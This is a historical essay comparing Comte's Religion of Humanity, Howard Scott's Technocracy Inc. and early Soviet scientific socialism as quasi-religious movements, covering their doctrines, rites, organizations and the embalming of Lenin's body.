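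Mill answered Comte that people trust astronomers because astronomers agree, not because an academy issues decrees. If moral philosophers ever agreed, they would gain the same influence without an organization. Until then, an organization could only impose the views of one party. Mill thought an organized authority was necessary only for telling each person his particular duty, and he called that spiritual despotism. He also doubted that Comte's spiritual power would stay separate from government, since teachers who could turn public opinion against any ruler would have the ruler's power without his responsibilities.

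Mill's argument is stronger. Observation can show that an astronomer predicted an eclipse wrongly, but no comparable event could show that Comte was wrong to want widows never to remarry. As a safeguard, Comte allowed the public to ignore an unjust ruling and any believer to speak out against a corrupt priest. But the public would have learned its morals from the priests, who were to teach every child from fourteen to twenty-one.

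### The religion as he designed it

Comte founded the Positivist Society in 1848, on the model of the Jacobin Club, and the Religion of Humanity in 1849. On 19 October 1851, at the end of a lecture course, he summed up for five hours and then claimed the general direction of the world for the "servants of Humanity". He declared that all servants of God, "Catholic, Protestant, or Deist", were to lose political supremacy. The next year he wrote the *Catechism*, a series of conversations between a priest and a woman who calls him "my father", to win over women and workers. He admitted that his readers would have to learn the terms "static", "dynamic", "objective" and "subjective", but thought this unavoidable.

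Comte's followers worshipped Humanity, or the Great Being. It consists mainly of dead people who served others, together with the animals that helped them, and excludes those who were only a burden. Unlike an almighty God, Humanity needs its worshippers. The only immortality is "subjective", meaning that the dead live on in the minds of others. Comte's religion therefore meets the condition of having no god and no afterlife more exactly than the Saint-Simonians' did.

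Comte divided the religion into worship, doctrine and regime. Worship trained the feelings, doctrine consisted of the sciences in their proper order, and the regime governed conduct, including the use of wine. Private worship came first. A man prayed to three "guardian angels", his mother, wife and daughter, and a woman prayed to her mother, husband and son. The morning prayer lasted an hour and was said kneeling at a household altar. The evening prayer, said in bed, lasted half an hour, and the midday prayer lasted 15 minutes. Anyone who woke at night could repeat the midday prayer, bringing the daily total to two hours. Believers had to compose the prayers themselves. They began by picturing the loved person, fixing first the place, then the posture and then the clothes.

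Comte drew up a calendar for public worship, with 1789 as year one. It has thirteen months of four weeks each, or 364 days. A festival of the dead completes the year, and leap years add a festival for women. Neither day belongs to a week, so a given date always falls on the same weekday. The months are named after great men, from Moses and Homer to Descartes, Frederick the Great and the physiologist Bichat, and the weeks and days are named after lesser figures.

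Comte regarded this calendar of heroes as provisional. In the permanent one, each month honours a social bond, a stage of history or a class. The thirteenth month belongs to the workers, and its four Sundays celebrate active workers, working-class women, workers inclined towards art or science, and beggars.

Accounts of the religion differ over whether it had seven sacraments or nine. Pickering gives seven for the plan of 1849, but by 1852 the *Catechism* has nine:

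| Sacrament | Age (for men) | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Birth | The parents promise to prepare the child to serve Humanity |
| Initiation | 14 | The priests take over the child's education from the mother |
| Admission | 21 | Education ends and service begins |
| Destination | 28 | The choice of a career |
| Marriage | 28 to 35 | A union that outlasts death, since the survivor may not remarry |
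| Maturity | 42 | Full responsibility for one's acts |
| Retirement | 63 | A man gives up his post and names his successor |
| Transformation | Death | The priest assesses the life that is ending |
| Incorporation | Seven years after death | The priests decide whether the dead person joins Humanity |

Women did not receive the sacraments of maturity and retirement, and they received destination at the same time as admission, because Comte thought all women had the same vocation.

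The last rite shows how much power Comte meant the priests to have. When a mill owner dies, for example, his body lies in the town cemetery for seven years, so that quarrels can cool while people who knew him are still alive. The priests then judge him. If they approve, they lead a procession that carries his remains to the sacred wood around the temple, where he gets an inscription, a bust or a statue, according to his merit. They also honour his wife and mother there, and any animals that helped him. If he was notably wicked, they have his remains moved to waste ground, among executed criminals, suicides and men killed in duels. The priests control the only immortality the religion recognizes, so the mill owner has good reason to listen to them while he is alive.

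Priests could also sanction the living. A priest would first rebuke an offender before his family and friends, then condemn him publicly in the temple, and finally excommunicate him. Comte imagined an excommunicated rich man who keeps all his property but has to find his own food because his servants and even his relatives have deserted him. The law would not enforce these sanctions or make anyone take the sacraments.

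In Comte's plan, a candidate for the priesthood would enter at twenty-eight on £120 a year. He would become a vicar at thirty-five, on £240, and teach all the sciences in turn before he could become a full priest at forty-two, on £480. Priests had to be married and to give up all property, including any inheritance, so that they could advise the rich without becoming rich themselves. Two thousand colleges of ten clergy each would serve the West. The High Priest of Humanity, based in Paris on £2,400 a year, would preside over them and have sole power to ordain, move and dismiss clergy. He would choose his own successor, subject to the consent of four national superiors.

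Comte took the office of High Priest and evidently performed its duties, since Pickering cites a register of the marriages he recorded. He also sent an envoy to Rome to propose an alliance with the Jesuits. His religion had all four features of a quasi-religious institution on paper, but the enforcement of orthodoxy is the hardest to find in practice, since his best-known opponents left voluntarily.

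### Grief or a plan?

In 1844 Comte met Clotilde de Vaux, a Catholic who was not free to remarry. He fell in love with her, but she died of tuberculosis in April 1846, at about thirty. He made a cult of her memory and credited her with his "moral regeneration". Raymond Aron, whom Ataman quotes, thought that Comte would probably never have conceived the religion without her and that readers were free to treat it as "a biographical accident".

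The dates make that hard to accept for the religion as a whole. Lévy-Bruhl's *The Philosophy of Auguste Comte* records that in 1824 Comte already called it "pure folly" to discuss institutions before society's spiritual reconstitution was well advanced. His essay on the spiritual power followed within a few years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the *Course* as a detour, which Comte expected to take a few years but took sixteen. At its end, in 1842, he announced the political treatise he later published as the *System of Positive Polity* (1851–1854).

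However, Wernick notes that the spiritual power in the early essay was a moral authority to run education and advise rulers, and that Comte had no thought at the time of founding a new faith. So each explanation accounts for a different part of the religion. The teachers, their independence from government and their control of education date from the 1820s. The guardian angels, the hours of prayer and the ban on remarriage came after Clotilde's death. Every temple was to have an image of a woman of thirty with a child in her arms, and Clotilde was about that age when she died.

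The Saint-Simonians started from much the same theory of history as Comte, shared his admiration for de Maistre, and had priests by 1830 without any bereavement like his. A reformer who believed that society needed an organized authority over belief could therefore come to found a church with or without such a loss. Clotilde's death probably determined what Comte's church would look like, and perhaps when he founded it.

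Comte's career also influenced his religion. He failed to get a chair in the history of science at the Collège de France, and twice failed to become a professor at the École polytechnique. In 1842 he published a preface about his treatment that ended any hope of a university post. He eventually lost his remaining work at the École and lived on a "voluntary subsidy" started by English followers. He had once meant scientists to hold the spiritual power, but after breaking with them he put his hopes in women and workers, who had no part in academic appointments.

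Comte lived on the subsidy much as Weber's charismatic leader lives on gifts, and he planned for believers' contributions to support the first priests in the same way. This does not show that he founded the religion for the money. If he had been thinking only of his income, he would have kept writing philosophy, because his most famous admirers, Mill and Émile Littré, the scholar who had made Comte known in France, both rejected the religion.

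Their verdict became the standard one, with a "good Comte" who wrote the *Course* and a "bad Comte" who wrote the *System*. Mill's own view was more mixed. He thought a religion without a God was possible, and that Comte was justified in trying to create one. He also traced the later despotism to the spiritual power already present in the *Course*. If he was right, readers cannot accept all of the *Course* while rejecting the *System*. In practice, they kept the account of science, which does not depend on any clergy.

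### The churches after 1857

Littré broke with Comte soon after December 1851, when Comte applauded Louis-Napoleon's coup. Littré refused to follow him on the coup or on religion, but continued to defend the positivism of the *Course*. Most people who have called themselves positivists since then have meant something closer to Littré's version than to Comte's.

Comte died in September 1857. His rule for choosing a successor required the consent of national superiors who did not exist. Pierre Laffitte, his executor, was elected director in Paris, and his authority was open to challenge from the start.

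Richard Congreve, an English clergyman in the Anglican church and an Oxford tutor, resigned his posts in 1854 to devote himself to positivism. He translated the *Catechism* and took a medical degree, because a priest of Humanity had to know the sciences. In 1867 he founded the London Positivist Society. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Religion of Humanity*, he rejected Laffitte's leadership in 1878 and set up a Church of Humanity in which nobody ranked above him. Frederic Harrison, a critic and historian who had belonged to Congreve's circle at Oxford, stayed on Laffitte's side. The London society lasted until 1974.

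In New York, the journalist David Croly and others founded a society in 1867 or 1868. By 1872 it had about forty regular attenders, and its president had started calling himself a priest. The members held at least one presentation, for Croly's son Herbert. The parents renounced "all the sins of inordinate selfishness" instead of the devil, as Christians do, and the ceremony included a positivist version of the Lord's Prayer. A stricter group had left in 1869. The rest wavered between following Congreve and following Laffitte, and the society dissolved in the 1890s.

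Brazil had the most durable church. Positivists formed a society in Rio de Janeiro in 1876, and the Positivist Church of Brazil dates from 1881. They built temples in Rio in the 1890s, and three other Brazilian societies also had temples. They were still using Comte's calendar in 1936, when the title page of a prayer by Congreve, *Prece á Humanidade*, gave the date as 1 Moses 148 (1 January 1936). The temple in the Glória district of Rio held weekly services, with classical music, readings from Comte and debate, until 2009, when the roof collapsed because termites had weakened the beams. The World Religions and Spirituality Project counts only a handful of congregations left in the world, each with about a dozen people.

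No reliable total exists for the movement at its height. The forty people in New York were few compared with the 20,000 clergy Comte planned for the West alone, and no evidence suggests that any congregation outside Brazil was much more successful.

### Why the church stayed small

Meanwhile, George Eliot and the founders of academic sociology in France, Germany and the United States drew on Comte's philosophy, which also had followers in India and Mexico. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the secular character of modern Turkey partly to his influence on the Young Turks.

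Ataman credits Mill with the remark that few religious people want a religion without God and few unbelievers want a religion at all. This must explain part of the religion's failure. The Saint-Simonians, who did have a God, drew crowds in Belgium, though they also had a newspaper and touring preachers. Comte had a catechism full of technical terms, which he had written for workers. Their response disappointed him so much that in 1855 he addressed an appeal to conservatives instead. The people who came to the New York society were mostly lawyers, doctors, journalists and academics, who had plenty of other places to discuss ideas.

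Ataman also blames the burden of the rules, and is partly right. Two hours of prayer was a lot to ask of someone who joined because of a book on the sciences. But other religions have asked for as much and grown, so the burden cannot be the whole explanation. Comte's converts may have received too little in return. The only afterlife he offered them was in the community's memory, and a congregation of forty could not promise that anyone would remember its dead for long.

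Disputes over authority did further damage. Comte had designed a church with one head and no way to replace him until the church had grown large. Every small society then had to decide whom to obey, and several broke up over it. Readers of the *Course* avoided this problem because they could accept its classification of the sciences without accepting the rest or obeying anyone in Paris.

Brazil allows a direct comparison of the philosophy and the church, since both were strong there. Positivism influenced the country's schools and the republicans who overthrew the emperor in November 1889. Raimundo Teixeira Mendes, a founder of the Brazilian church, designed the new republic's flag, which still carries the words "Order and Progress". Comte had used that motto before Clotilde died. In 1847 he changed it to begin with love, but the flag has the older version.

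## Technocracy Inc.: from an energy survey to a uniformed organization

Howard Scott (1890–1970), who led the American movement called Technocracy, thought the truths of science needed no guardian, whereas Comte had wanted priests to guard them. In a 1921 interview reprinted in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*, he told a reporter that engineers "do not disagree on facts", because they find out whatever they don't know. He had no interest in winning over the public either, reasoning that the steam engine had never needed a press agent. Twenty years later he headed an organization with a uniform, a salute and its own textbook.

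### Why the Price System had to fail

The Technocrats used the term "Price System" for any economy that distributes goods by money prices, including the Soviet one. Scott argued that this system would collapse in North America, and his argument began with energy. By his figures, Americans in 1800 used at most 2,000 kilocalories a day per person from sources outside their own bodies, and by 1929 they used more than 150,000. Machines running on this energy took over people's work. Scott liked to cite the glass blowers, whose union was once so exclusive that a man practically had to be born into it. Then an inventor built a machine that rolled out sheet glass with a couple of people at the switchboard.

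While the economy was expanding quickly, displaced workers could find other jobs. Scott thought this had ended. He usually dated the peak of American employment to 1919 and the peak of production to 1929, so for ten years output had grown while jobs disappeared. Because total wages depend on total hours worked, the public was earning less just as the factories could make more, and it could not buy what they made.

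Lenders had hidden the gap by letting people and firms buy on credit. Scott argued that debts on this scale stay sound only if the economy grows by more than 5 per cent a year, and growth was slowing as the population levelled off. Private lenders would run out of investments, the government would borrow in their place, and eventually the whole system would collapse. He didn't blame the bankers, who he thought were only following the existing rules.

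Technocrats argued that machines could produce plenty but wages could not distribute it, so they proposed to stop distributing goods through wages. In a new society called the Technate, engineers would run the continent's industry as a single plant and give every adult an equal share of the output. *The Energy Certificate* (Fezer, 1938) explains how they would calculate the shares. They would add up all the energy the continent converted in about fourteen months, then subtract the energy needed to run and replace the equipment and to provide common services, such as local transport and public health. They would divide the rest equally among everyone over twenty-five.

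Suppose a community of 100 adults, with no children, converts 1,500,000 units of energy. Upkeep and common services take 191,000 units, which leaves 1,309,000, or 13,090 for each person. A man buys a pair of shoes that took 23 units to make, and he has 13,067 left. (The balances of 13,090 and 13,067 come from Fezer's specimen certificate.) The purchase cancels the 23 units, so nobody receives them, but planners can see from a code on the used certificate that someone has bought men's low shoes in size 11. The man cannot save, lend or give away his remaining units, which expire at the end of the period. Since nobody can become a creditor under these rules, there is no debt.

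In 1964, J. Kaye Faulkner, an economist writing a dissertation on the movement, wrote to Scott with the main objection to his scheme. Economists criticized it, Faulkner wrote, because it had "no theory of value, no demand theory" (the letters appear in Scott, 1965, *History and Purpose of Technocracy*). Energy is one input to making a thing, and it doesn't measure how much people want it. If the planners make 50 pairs of black shoes and 50 of brown, all at 23 units, and 80 people want black, 30 of them will be disappointed. A shopkeeper would charge more for the black pairs. Technocrats could answer that planners would see the shortage from the codes and the factory would make more black shoes. That is a fair answer for shoes, but not for houses by the sea, because seaside land is limited.

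Choosing how to make things is harder still. One method might take 20 units of energy and four hours of a skilled shoemaker's time, and another 23 units and ten minutes. The first is better under energy accounting, even if the shoemaker is badly needed elsewhere. Fezer left human effort out of the accounts because it came to less than 2 per cent of the energy converted, but that percentage doesn't measure the value of skilled work.

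Fezer conceded that the certificates would not work under scarcity, so the scheme depended on abundance. Scott promised every adult the equivalent of $20,000 a year in 1929 money, which he put at 15 to 18 times the 1929 level, in return for 660 hours of work a year between the ages of 25 and 45. He offered little evidence that better management could raise output that much. He was also wrong that employment had peaked for good. It reached new highs during the Second World War and has grown for most of the time since, partly because people who save money on glass spend it on other things, and making those things takes workers.

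### From the Technical Alliance to the Hotel Pierre

Scott's early ally was the economist Thorstein Veblen, who argued in a series of essays in 1919 that financiers held back production to keep prices high, and imagined a "soviet of technicians" running industry in their place. They met in New York in 1918, and Scott became chief engineer of a small research group called the Technical Alliance. Its prospectus named Veblen and other eminent people as organizers. *The Technocrats 1919-1967* (Adair, 1970) cites a colleague of Veblen's who learned that most of them had not been consulted. The Alliance studied coal, milk distribution and industrial waste, partly for the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union. In 1921 a committee of members asked Scott for a detailed account of the group's finances. He refused to hand over the books, and the Alliance broke up.

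Scott spent the 1920s explaining energy to anyone in Greenwich Village who would listen. The Depression gave him a larger audience. Walter Rautenstrauch, head of industrial engineering at Columbia University, gave Scott space there to direct an Energy Survey of North America. M. King Hubbert, a young geophysicist, joined the survey, and a relief committee for architects supplied unemployed draftsmen. They planned 3,000 charts of production, employment and energy use over the previous century, and had finished about 150 by August 1932. The group called itself the Committee on Technocracy, a word that William Smyth, a Californian engineer, had used in print in 1919.

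That winter Technocracy became a craze. The *New York Times* ran more than 100 articles on it in three months. A West Coast press sold 10,000 copies of a pamphlet in two days and another 40,000 in two weeks. Reporters soon began looking into Scott, who was rumoured to have a Berlin degree and to have held important engineering posts abroad. They could confirm only a job at a wartime nitrate plant in Muscle Shoals, Alabama, and a small business in New Jersey selling paints and thinners. Guido Marx, an engineer whom Veblen had invited to New York, had already concluded in 1920 from Scott's misuse of technical terms that he was not a trained technician.

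On 13 January 1933 Scott answered his critics at the Hotel Pierre in New York, in a speech to a dinner audience of bankers, industrialists and artists that was broadcast on a national radio network. He groped for words and sneered. Everybody was asking how Technocracy would take power, and he said that it "has no theory of the assumption of power". He later said that he had got out of a sickbed to speak, and later still that he had been drugged. Within two weeks Rautenstrauch and three other leading members of the survey had resigned, citing some of Scott's statements.

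Opinion seems to have turned against Technocracy before the speech, which many accounts blame for the collapse of public interest. The sociologist Henry Elsner counted the *New York Times* articles that took a side, and Adair reproduces his figures. Between Christmas and 14 January, 17 were hostile and 10 friendly. In the next two weeks, 21 were hostile and 8 friendly. The speech probably hastened a decline that reporters' questions had begun.

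Scott formed Technocracy Inc. in March 1933. The rival Continental Committee on Technocracy had started as a group of publishers and journalists who answered the public's letters so that Scott could continue his research. The writer Harold Loeb became its best-known figure. Adair attributes the division between the two organizations to a disagreement over whether Technocrats should work for change or wait for it. Loeb's side leaned towards reforms that people could adopt without waiting for a collapse, and several of its members found work on a federal survey of the country's productive capacity. Thirty years later, Scott insisted that Loeb had never been a Technocrat.

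### Grey suits and numbered sections

Technocracy Inc. spread west, with active centres in Chicago, Denver, Los Angeles and Vancouver. In 1934 Scott claimed half a million members in California alone. That would have been about one Californian in twelve, and nobody has substantiated it. The Brooklyn Rail's *Technocracy 2.0*, an essay that traces Silicon Valley's politics back to the movement, credits it with hundreds of thousands of members in the late 1930s but cites no source. When Faulkner asked for membership figures in 1964, Scott answered most of his other questions but not that one. Adair estimates that membership peaked between 1938 and 1940, long after most historians of the Depression stop mentioning the movement.

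The organization replaced place names with numbers. Its branch in Akron, Ohio, was Section 3 of Regional Division 8141. The division's number came from the south-east corner of Akron's square on the map, at 81 degrees west and 41 degrees north. Scott had designed the system to ignore political boundaries, which the Technate would abolish.

Members learned the theory from the *Technocracy Study Course*, which Hubbert largely wrote and the organization first published in 1934. Twenty of its 22 lessons cover basic science. Local sections ran classes on it, and by late 1935 Scott expected them to produce a corps of trained speakers.

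Technocracy Inc. did not admit anyone who belonged to a political party. Members could vote, though Scott called voting an idiosyncrasy of the human mind and advised them to get paid for it. He also ruled out elections within the movement. "We are not democratic in our methods," he told a painters' union in Chicago in 1936, adding that he was looking for people who could take orders or give them.

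The uniform seems to have come after that. Ralph Chaplin, a former editor for the Industrial Workers of the World, remembered Scott in a grey suit during the Chicago World's Fair of 1933, with "all the technocrats" saluting him in public. Scott replied that he had worn blue in 1933, 1934 and 1936 and had photographs to prove it. By the early 1940s the uniform was certainly grey. Temple (1944), a hostile witness, described uniforms, salutes, fleets of grey cars and Scott now posing as "a Leader and a Man of Destiny". Members saluted Scott, whom they called the Chief Engineer, and their emblem was the Monad, a circle with two interlocking halves like the Chinese yin-yang sign.

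In June 1940 the Canadian government banned the organization as harmful to the war effort. Scott said the real reason was that his programme of "total conscription", which covered property as well as men, embarrassed a prime minister who had promised French Canadians no conscription. This explanation makes Technocracy look good, and Scott offered no document to support it, but the government did lift the ban in October 1943. In the United States, members bought newspaper advertisements for the same programme. Some on the Pacific coast also paid for advertisements asking President Roosevelt to make Scott Director General of Defense, but Scott said headquarters stopped these.

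On 1 July 1947, members drove from California to Vancouver in a huge motorcade they called Operation Columbia. The public took little notice. Technocracy Inc.'s own history dates the organization's decline from that year, and a schism followed in 1948. Scott remained in charge until he died in January 1970.

### Church, army or study group?

Historians have called the later Technocracy Inc. a cult or a pseudo-religion, pointing to its insignia, its deference to Scott and its fixed text. Of the four signs of a quasi-religious institution, Technocracy's record most clearly shows an office that rules on belief, since Scott decided what counted as Technocracy. He refused to approve Loeb's book about life in the Technate, and by his account three publishers then turned it down. His rulings covered economics and politics, but he seems to have said little about how members should marry or raise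 their children.

The evidence for enforced orthodoxy is suggestive but incomplete. Scott recalled dismissing two members who had once belonged to the Industrial Workers of the World for "conduct unbecoming a Technocrat", but he didn't say what they had done. The ban on party members kept out people with rival doctrines, though it was based on affiliation, not opinion. Adair finds that the schism of 1948 was over the old question of whether to act or to wait, which was a dispute about doctrine. But a split, like Bazard's departure from the Saint-Simonians, is weaker evidence of enforcement than an expulsion.

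Technocrats practised little worship. Their salute was a set action that marked membership, but they had no known ceremonies for births, marriages or deaths. The closest thing to a festival on record is a pair of "birthday talks" that Scott gave in New York in the springs of 1952 and 1953, which sound more like an annual dinner. In 1935 he complained that the Utopian Society, a Californian rival, had stolen most of its programme from Technocracy "with the exception of its ritual", so he evidently thought of ritual at that time as something other movements had.

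Scott's words came closest to being sacred. In 1989 the Akron section published a collection of his talks that it intended to be the most complete. It runs to nearly 2,000 pages, with blanks wherever the transcriber could not make out the recording. Members have been less reverent towards the rest of the canon, and their willingness to update it suggests that they do not treat it as scripture. The *Technocracy Study Course Supplement to lesson 21* (2010) calls the course the organization's "most basic and authoritative publication", and then elaborates on its design for the energy certificate. A later preface to Fezer's pamphlet suggests replacing the paper booklet with a plastic card and a microchip.

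Uniforms and salutes were also common in the politics of the time. Italy had its Blackshirts, Ireland its Blueshirts and the United States its Silver Shirts. In a radio talk in February 1935, Scott had called his organization "the Technological Army of the New America", and its grey suits and numbered divisions fit the model of an army better than that of a church. On the four signs, Technocracy Inc. is a much weaker case than the Saint-Simonians or the Religion of Humanity, because it had a recognized authority over doctrine but only fragments of the other three signs.

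Elsner's case for a religious reading depends more on what members expected than on ceremonies. He called the movement "messianic scientism", meaning that it looked to science and a single leader for deliverance. Adair develops this into a comparison with millennial movements, whose followers expect a final transformation of the world and do not think they have to bring it about themselves. Technocracy Inc.'s *Technocracy Study Course* partly supports the comparison. It announced that the continent had "a rendezvous with Destiny" and must choose between abundance and chaos within a few years. But it also gave members something to do, by asking for a disciplined mass movement that would be ready to run the machinery. Adair applies the comparison only to some parts of the movement at some times.

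Scott also gave dates for his predictions. In 1935 he said that America would have to set out on the road to the new order before 1940. He told an audience in Edmonton that Alberta's premier would be the province's last if he lasted his five-year term. In 1936 he thought the prospects of throwing another 15 million people out of work by 1940 or 1942 were "very good". None of these predictions came true. But in 1932 he had said that the banks would close by April 1933, and they closed in March. Members remembered that success, and the Akron volume of 1989 states that Technocracy's predictions "have all proved to be accurate".

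### Why it took this form

The historian William Akin, in *Technocracy and the American Dream* (1977), blamed the movement's failure on its lack of a workable theory of how to gain power. Scott defended this lack as a matter of professional role, writing that consulting engineers design a suspension bridge and other firms build it. But in January 1936 he told radio listeners that Technocracy would one day ask for their votes to abolish the Price System. Until then, members had no candidates to support and no bill to promote, but they could study, recruit, give money and drive in convoy.

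Akin was explaining a decline, but his argument also helps explain what the organization became. When a movement cannot act on the world, it spends more of its time on activities that display membership, and its members have few results by which to judge their leader. This explains why Technocrats put their energies into the organization itself, but not why they wore a uniform. Plenty of groups without a route to power, such as reading circles and learned societies, never adopted one, while the Blackshirts wore one on their way to governing Italy. The grey suits owed more to the fashions of the decade and to Scott's liking for command.

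Ridicule by outsiders probably had most effect on who joined, by keeping away people with a professional reputation to lose. A popular alternative explanation gives it a larger role, holding that the mockery of 1933 turned the Technocrats inward and made them secretive. Scott did treat ridicule as a kind of proof, telling an audience in 1935 that no movement "can get anywhere unless it is ridiculed". But if he was right about the blue suits, the uniform came more than three years after the worst of the mockery, and a group hiding from ridicule would not have painted its cars to match and driven them up the Pacific coast.

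The engineers' departure fits the dates better in one respect. After January 1933 Scott no longer had to satisfy Rautenstrauch or Columbia, and nobody of similar standing could make him correct a statement. Much the same had happened to Enfantin when Bazard left. But not all the scientists left. Hubbert stayed as Director of Education until about 1942, according to the Technocrats' page *M. King Hubbert*, so a working geophysicist was in charge of teaching the doctrine while the uniforms appeared. His presence kept thermodynamics in the syllabus but did not make Scott answerable to the members.

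The careers of those who left support Akin's account. They shared many of Scott's ideas, and the New Deal gave them a way to use their skills in government. Leon Henderson, one of the four who resigned in January 1933, became the federal government's wartime price administrator. There is no record that any of those who left founded a uniformed movement.

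## Soviet scientific socialism: official doctrine, the Lenin cult and invented rites

Unlike the Technocrats, the Bolsheviks had the power to put their doctrine into practice. This faction of Russian Marxists, led by Lenin, seized power in October 1917 and governed, later as the Communist Party, until 1991. They could print millions of copies of their doctrine, test people on it and imprison those who disagreed, which Enfantin, Comte and Scott never could. This makes the Soviet case hard to interpret, because people who could be imprisoned for dissent had a reason to act like believers.

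### What "scientific" meant

Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, explained scientific socialism in *Socialism: Utopian and Scientific* (1880). He classed Saint-Simon with the utopians, who had imagined a better society and hoped to persuade people to adopt it. In his view, Marx had made socialism a science through two discoveries. The first was that the way a society produces goods shapes its laws and ideas, and that history advances through struggles between the classes involved in production. The second was surplus value, the part of a worker's product that the employer keeps. Marxists concluded that capitalism was creating a large working class with every reason to overthrow it, so they had to prove only that socialism was coming, not that it was desirable. Stalin made the strongest claim for socialism as a science in 1938, when he wrote that the study of society could become "as precise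 a science as, let us say, biology".

Lenin argued in *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) that workers left to themselves get no further than trade unions, and that people who have studied socialist theory must bring it to them from outside. If the theory is true, those people know the laws of history and have a claim to lead. They understand the workers' interests better than the workers do, even when the workers have won a strike for higher pay and gone back to work content. Marxists also held that ideas express class interests, so they could explain a comrade's wrong opinion by saying he had gone over to another class, whether he knew it or not.

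Marx gave no dates for his predictions. He and Engels had mostly expected revolution to start in the industrial countries, and when it came in Russia, the Bolsheviks explained that capitalism had broken at its weakest link. They may have been right, but Marxist theory had no rule for who should decide between competing interpretations of it, and in the Soviet Union the party leaders decided.

Lenin defended this kind of certainty well before he took power. *From Positivism to Collectivism*, a study of the Bolshevik writer Anatoly Lunacharsky, describes the threat Lenin saw in the Austrian physicist Ernst Mach. Mach held that scientific laws are economical descriptions of our sensations rather than absolute truths about the world, which would make Marxism one useful hypothesis among others. Several of the ablest younger Bolsheviks admired Mach. Lenin replied in *Materialism and Empiriocriticism*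 (1909), calling Marxist philosophy "cast from a single piece of steel" and saying that nobody could remove one basic premise without departing from objective truth. Chemists had recently given up a basic premise of their own, that elements never change, without harming chemistry.

### The God-builders

Some of Mach's admirers deliberately tried to give Marxism the character of a religion. One was Lunacharsky (1875–1933), a playwright and critic who published *Religion and Socialism* in two volumes, in 1908 and 1911. Boer (2014), in an article also called *Religion and Socialism*, describes him as an avowed atheist who kept returning to religion. As a boy, Lunacharsky banged a silversmith's icon on a table and dared God to punish him. He later studied the history of religions in Paris, and again in a Moscow prison, where he spent six months in solitary confinement in 1899.

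Lunacharsky wanted to find socialism's place among the world's religions and to restore the enthusiasm that he thought Georgy Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, had driven out with "dry" economic theory. His God was humanity as it might become under socialism, and people would build it through revolution. The dead would live on in the deeds and memory of the working class. He drew on Comte's Religion of Humanity but replaced Comte's Humanity, which consisted mostly of the dead, with one made up mostly of people not yet born.

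Maxim Gorky turned the idea into a novel, *A Confession* (1908), in which a wanderer looking for God finds him in the working people. At the end, the united will of a crowd makes a paralysed girl walk. The next year Gorky hosted a school on Capri where Lunacharsky and the philosopher Alexander Bogdanov taught Russian workers.

Lenin persuaded the editors of the Bolshevik paper *Proletary* to condemn God-building. In 1913 he wrote to Gorky that seeking a god differed from building one "no more than a yellow devil differs from a blue devil". He thought a refined idea of God did more harm than a crude one, because people were slower to see through it. Boer thinks Lenin's motives were as much political as theoretical. The God-builders overlapped with a group that wanted the party to withdraw its deputies from the Duma, the Russian parliament, and give up legal political work. Lenin attacked all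 these positions together, and in June 1909 his allies expelled Bogdanov from the Bolshevik faction.

The Bolsheviks were therefore passing resolutions on philosophy eight years before they had any police to enforce them. They were also still willing to forgive Lunacharsky. When he came back to the party in 1917, Lenin made him Commissar of Enlightenment, in charge of education and the arts. Soviet editors left his book out of the eight-volume edition of his works in the 1960s, and when Boer and a colleague looked for the Russian text, the copy in St Petersburg was too fragile to scan. God-building never had a congregation or a clergy. It matters to the later Lenin cult mainly because it may have influenced two of the men who looked after Lenin's body.

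### Lenin's body

People began praising Lenin while he was alive, though he disliked it. Frithjof Benjamin Schenk, in a chapter of Schönpflug and Schulze Wessel's *Redefining the Sacred* (2012), describes how the praise grew after Lenin survived an assassination attempt in August 1918. Grigory Zinoviev, who ran the party in Petrograd, called him a leader "by the grace of God". Lenin did not stop the speeches at the party's celebration of his fiftieth birthday in 1920, but he arrived only when they were over and thanked everyone for sparing him from them.

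Lenin approved of honouring dead heroes. In 1918 he ordered monuments to revolutionaries and great figures of culture, an idea he took from *The City of the Sun* by Campanella, a friar who had also used the phrase "political religion". Lunacharsky's list of people to honour had 63 names, from Spartacus to Robespierre. The government evidently could not make people revere whomever it chose. Most Russians had never heard of the foreigners on the list, and somebody blew up the bust of Robespierre in Moscow. The other statues soon crumbled because the sculptors had used concrete or gypsum.

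A stroke ended Lenin's political career in March 1923, and his colleagues, who had no successor of equal standing, began to turn his writings into a canon. They had already introduced the word "Leninism", and that spring they founded a Lenin Institute. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, asked readers to send in every scrap of paper with a mark in his handwriting. Lenin was still alive, and according to The Stalin Era, a blog that draws on the main scholarly studies, he had protested against the cult.

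Stalin may have suggested embalming Lenin in October 1923. *Lenin's Embalmers* in the London Review of Books cites one credible source for a secret meeting that month, where Stalin made the suggestion because comrades in the provinces considered it unthinkable to cremate a Russian. Trotsky, Nikolai Bukharin and Lev Kamenev objected, and one of them likened the idea to the priest-mongering that Lenin had denounced. Nobody took minutes, so the story rests on recollection.

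Lenin died on 21 January 1924. Two days later Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police, told the funeral committee that "kings are embalmed because they are kings". He thought the committee had only to decide how to preserve Lenin's body. On 26 January Stalin, who had spent five years in an Orthodox seminary, gave a speech in the form of an oath, with the refrain "We swear to you, Comrade Lenin".

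In *Pravda* on 30 January, Lenin's widow, Nadezhda Krupskaya, asked people not to let their sorrow turn into worship and not to build him monuments or palaces. Historians often cite this as her protest against the embalming. Posle's *Why Isn't Lenin Buried* points out that she did not mention burial in the article, and that the evidence for her opposition is the later recollection of a family friend, Vladimir Bonch-Bruevich. He himself had supported keeping the body so that Lenin could go on serving the workers' cause after death.

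Nobody seems to have planned at first to keep Lenin's body permanently. The doctors used formaldehyde, as they would for any funeral, and the leaders planned to bury him after about forty days. Crowds kept coming to see the body, more than 100,000 people in the first six weeks. Leonid Krasin, an engineer and government minister, proposed freezing it and had refrigeration equipment installed. Avel Enukidze, a senior official, warned colleagues not to promise anything about posterity, and Kliment Voroshilov, an army leader, said it would be good enough if the body lasted another year unchanged. When the skin began to discolour, the committee turned to the anatomist Vladimir Vorobiev and the biochemist Boris Zbarsky. Their chemical treatment worked, and their successors still repeat it.

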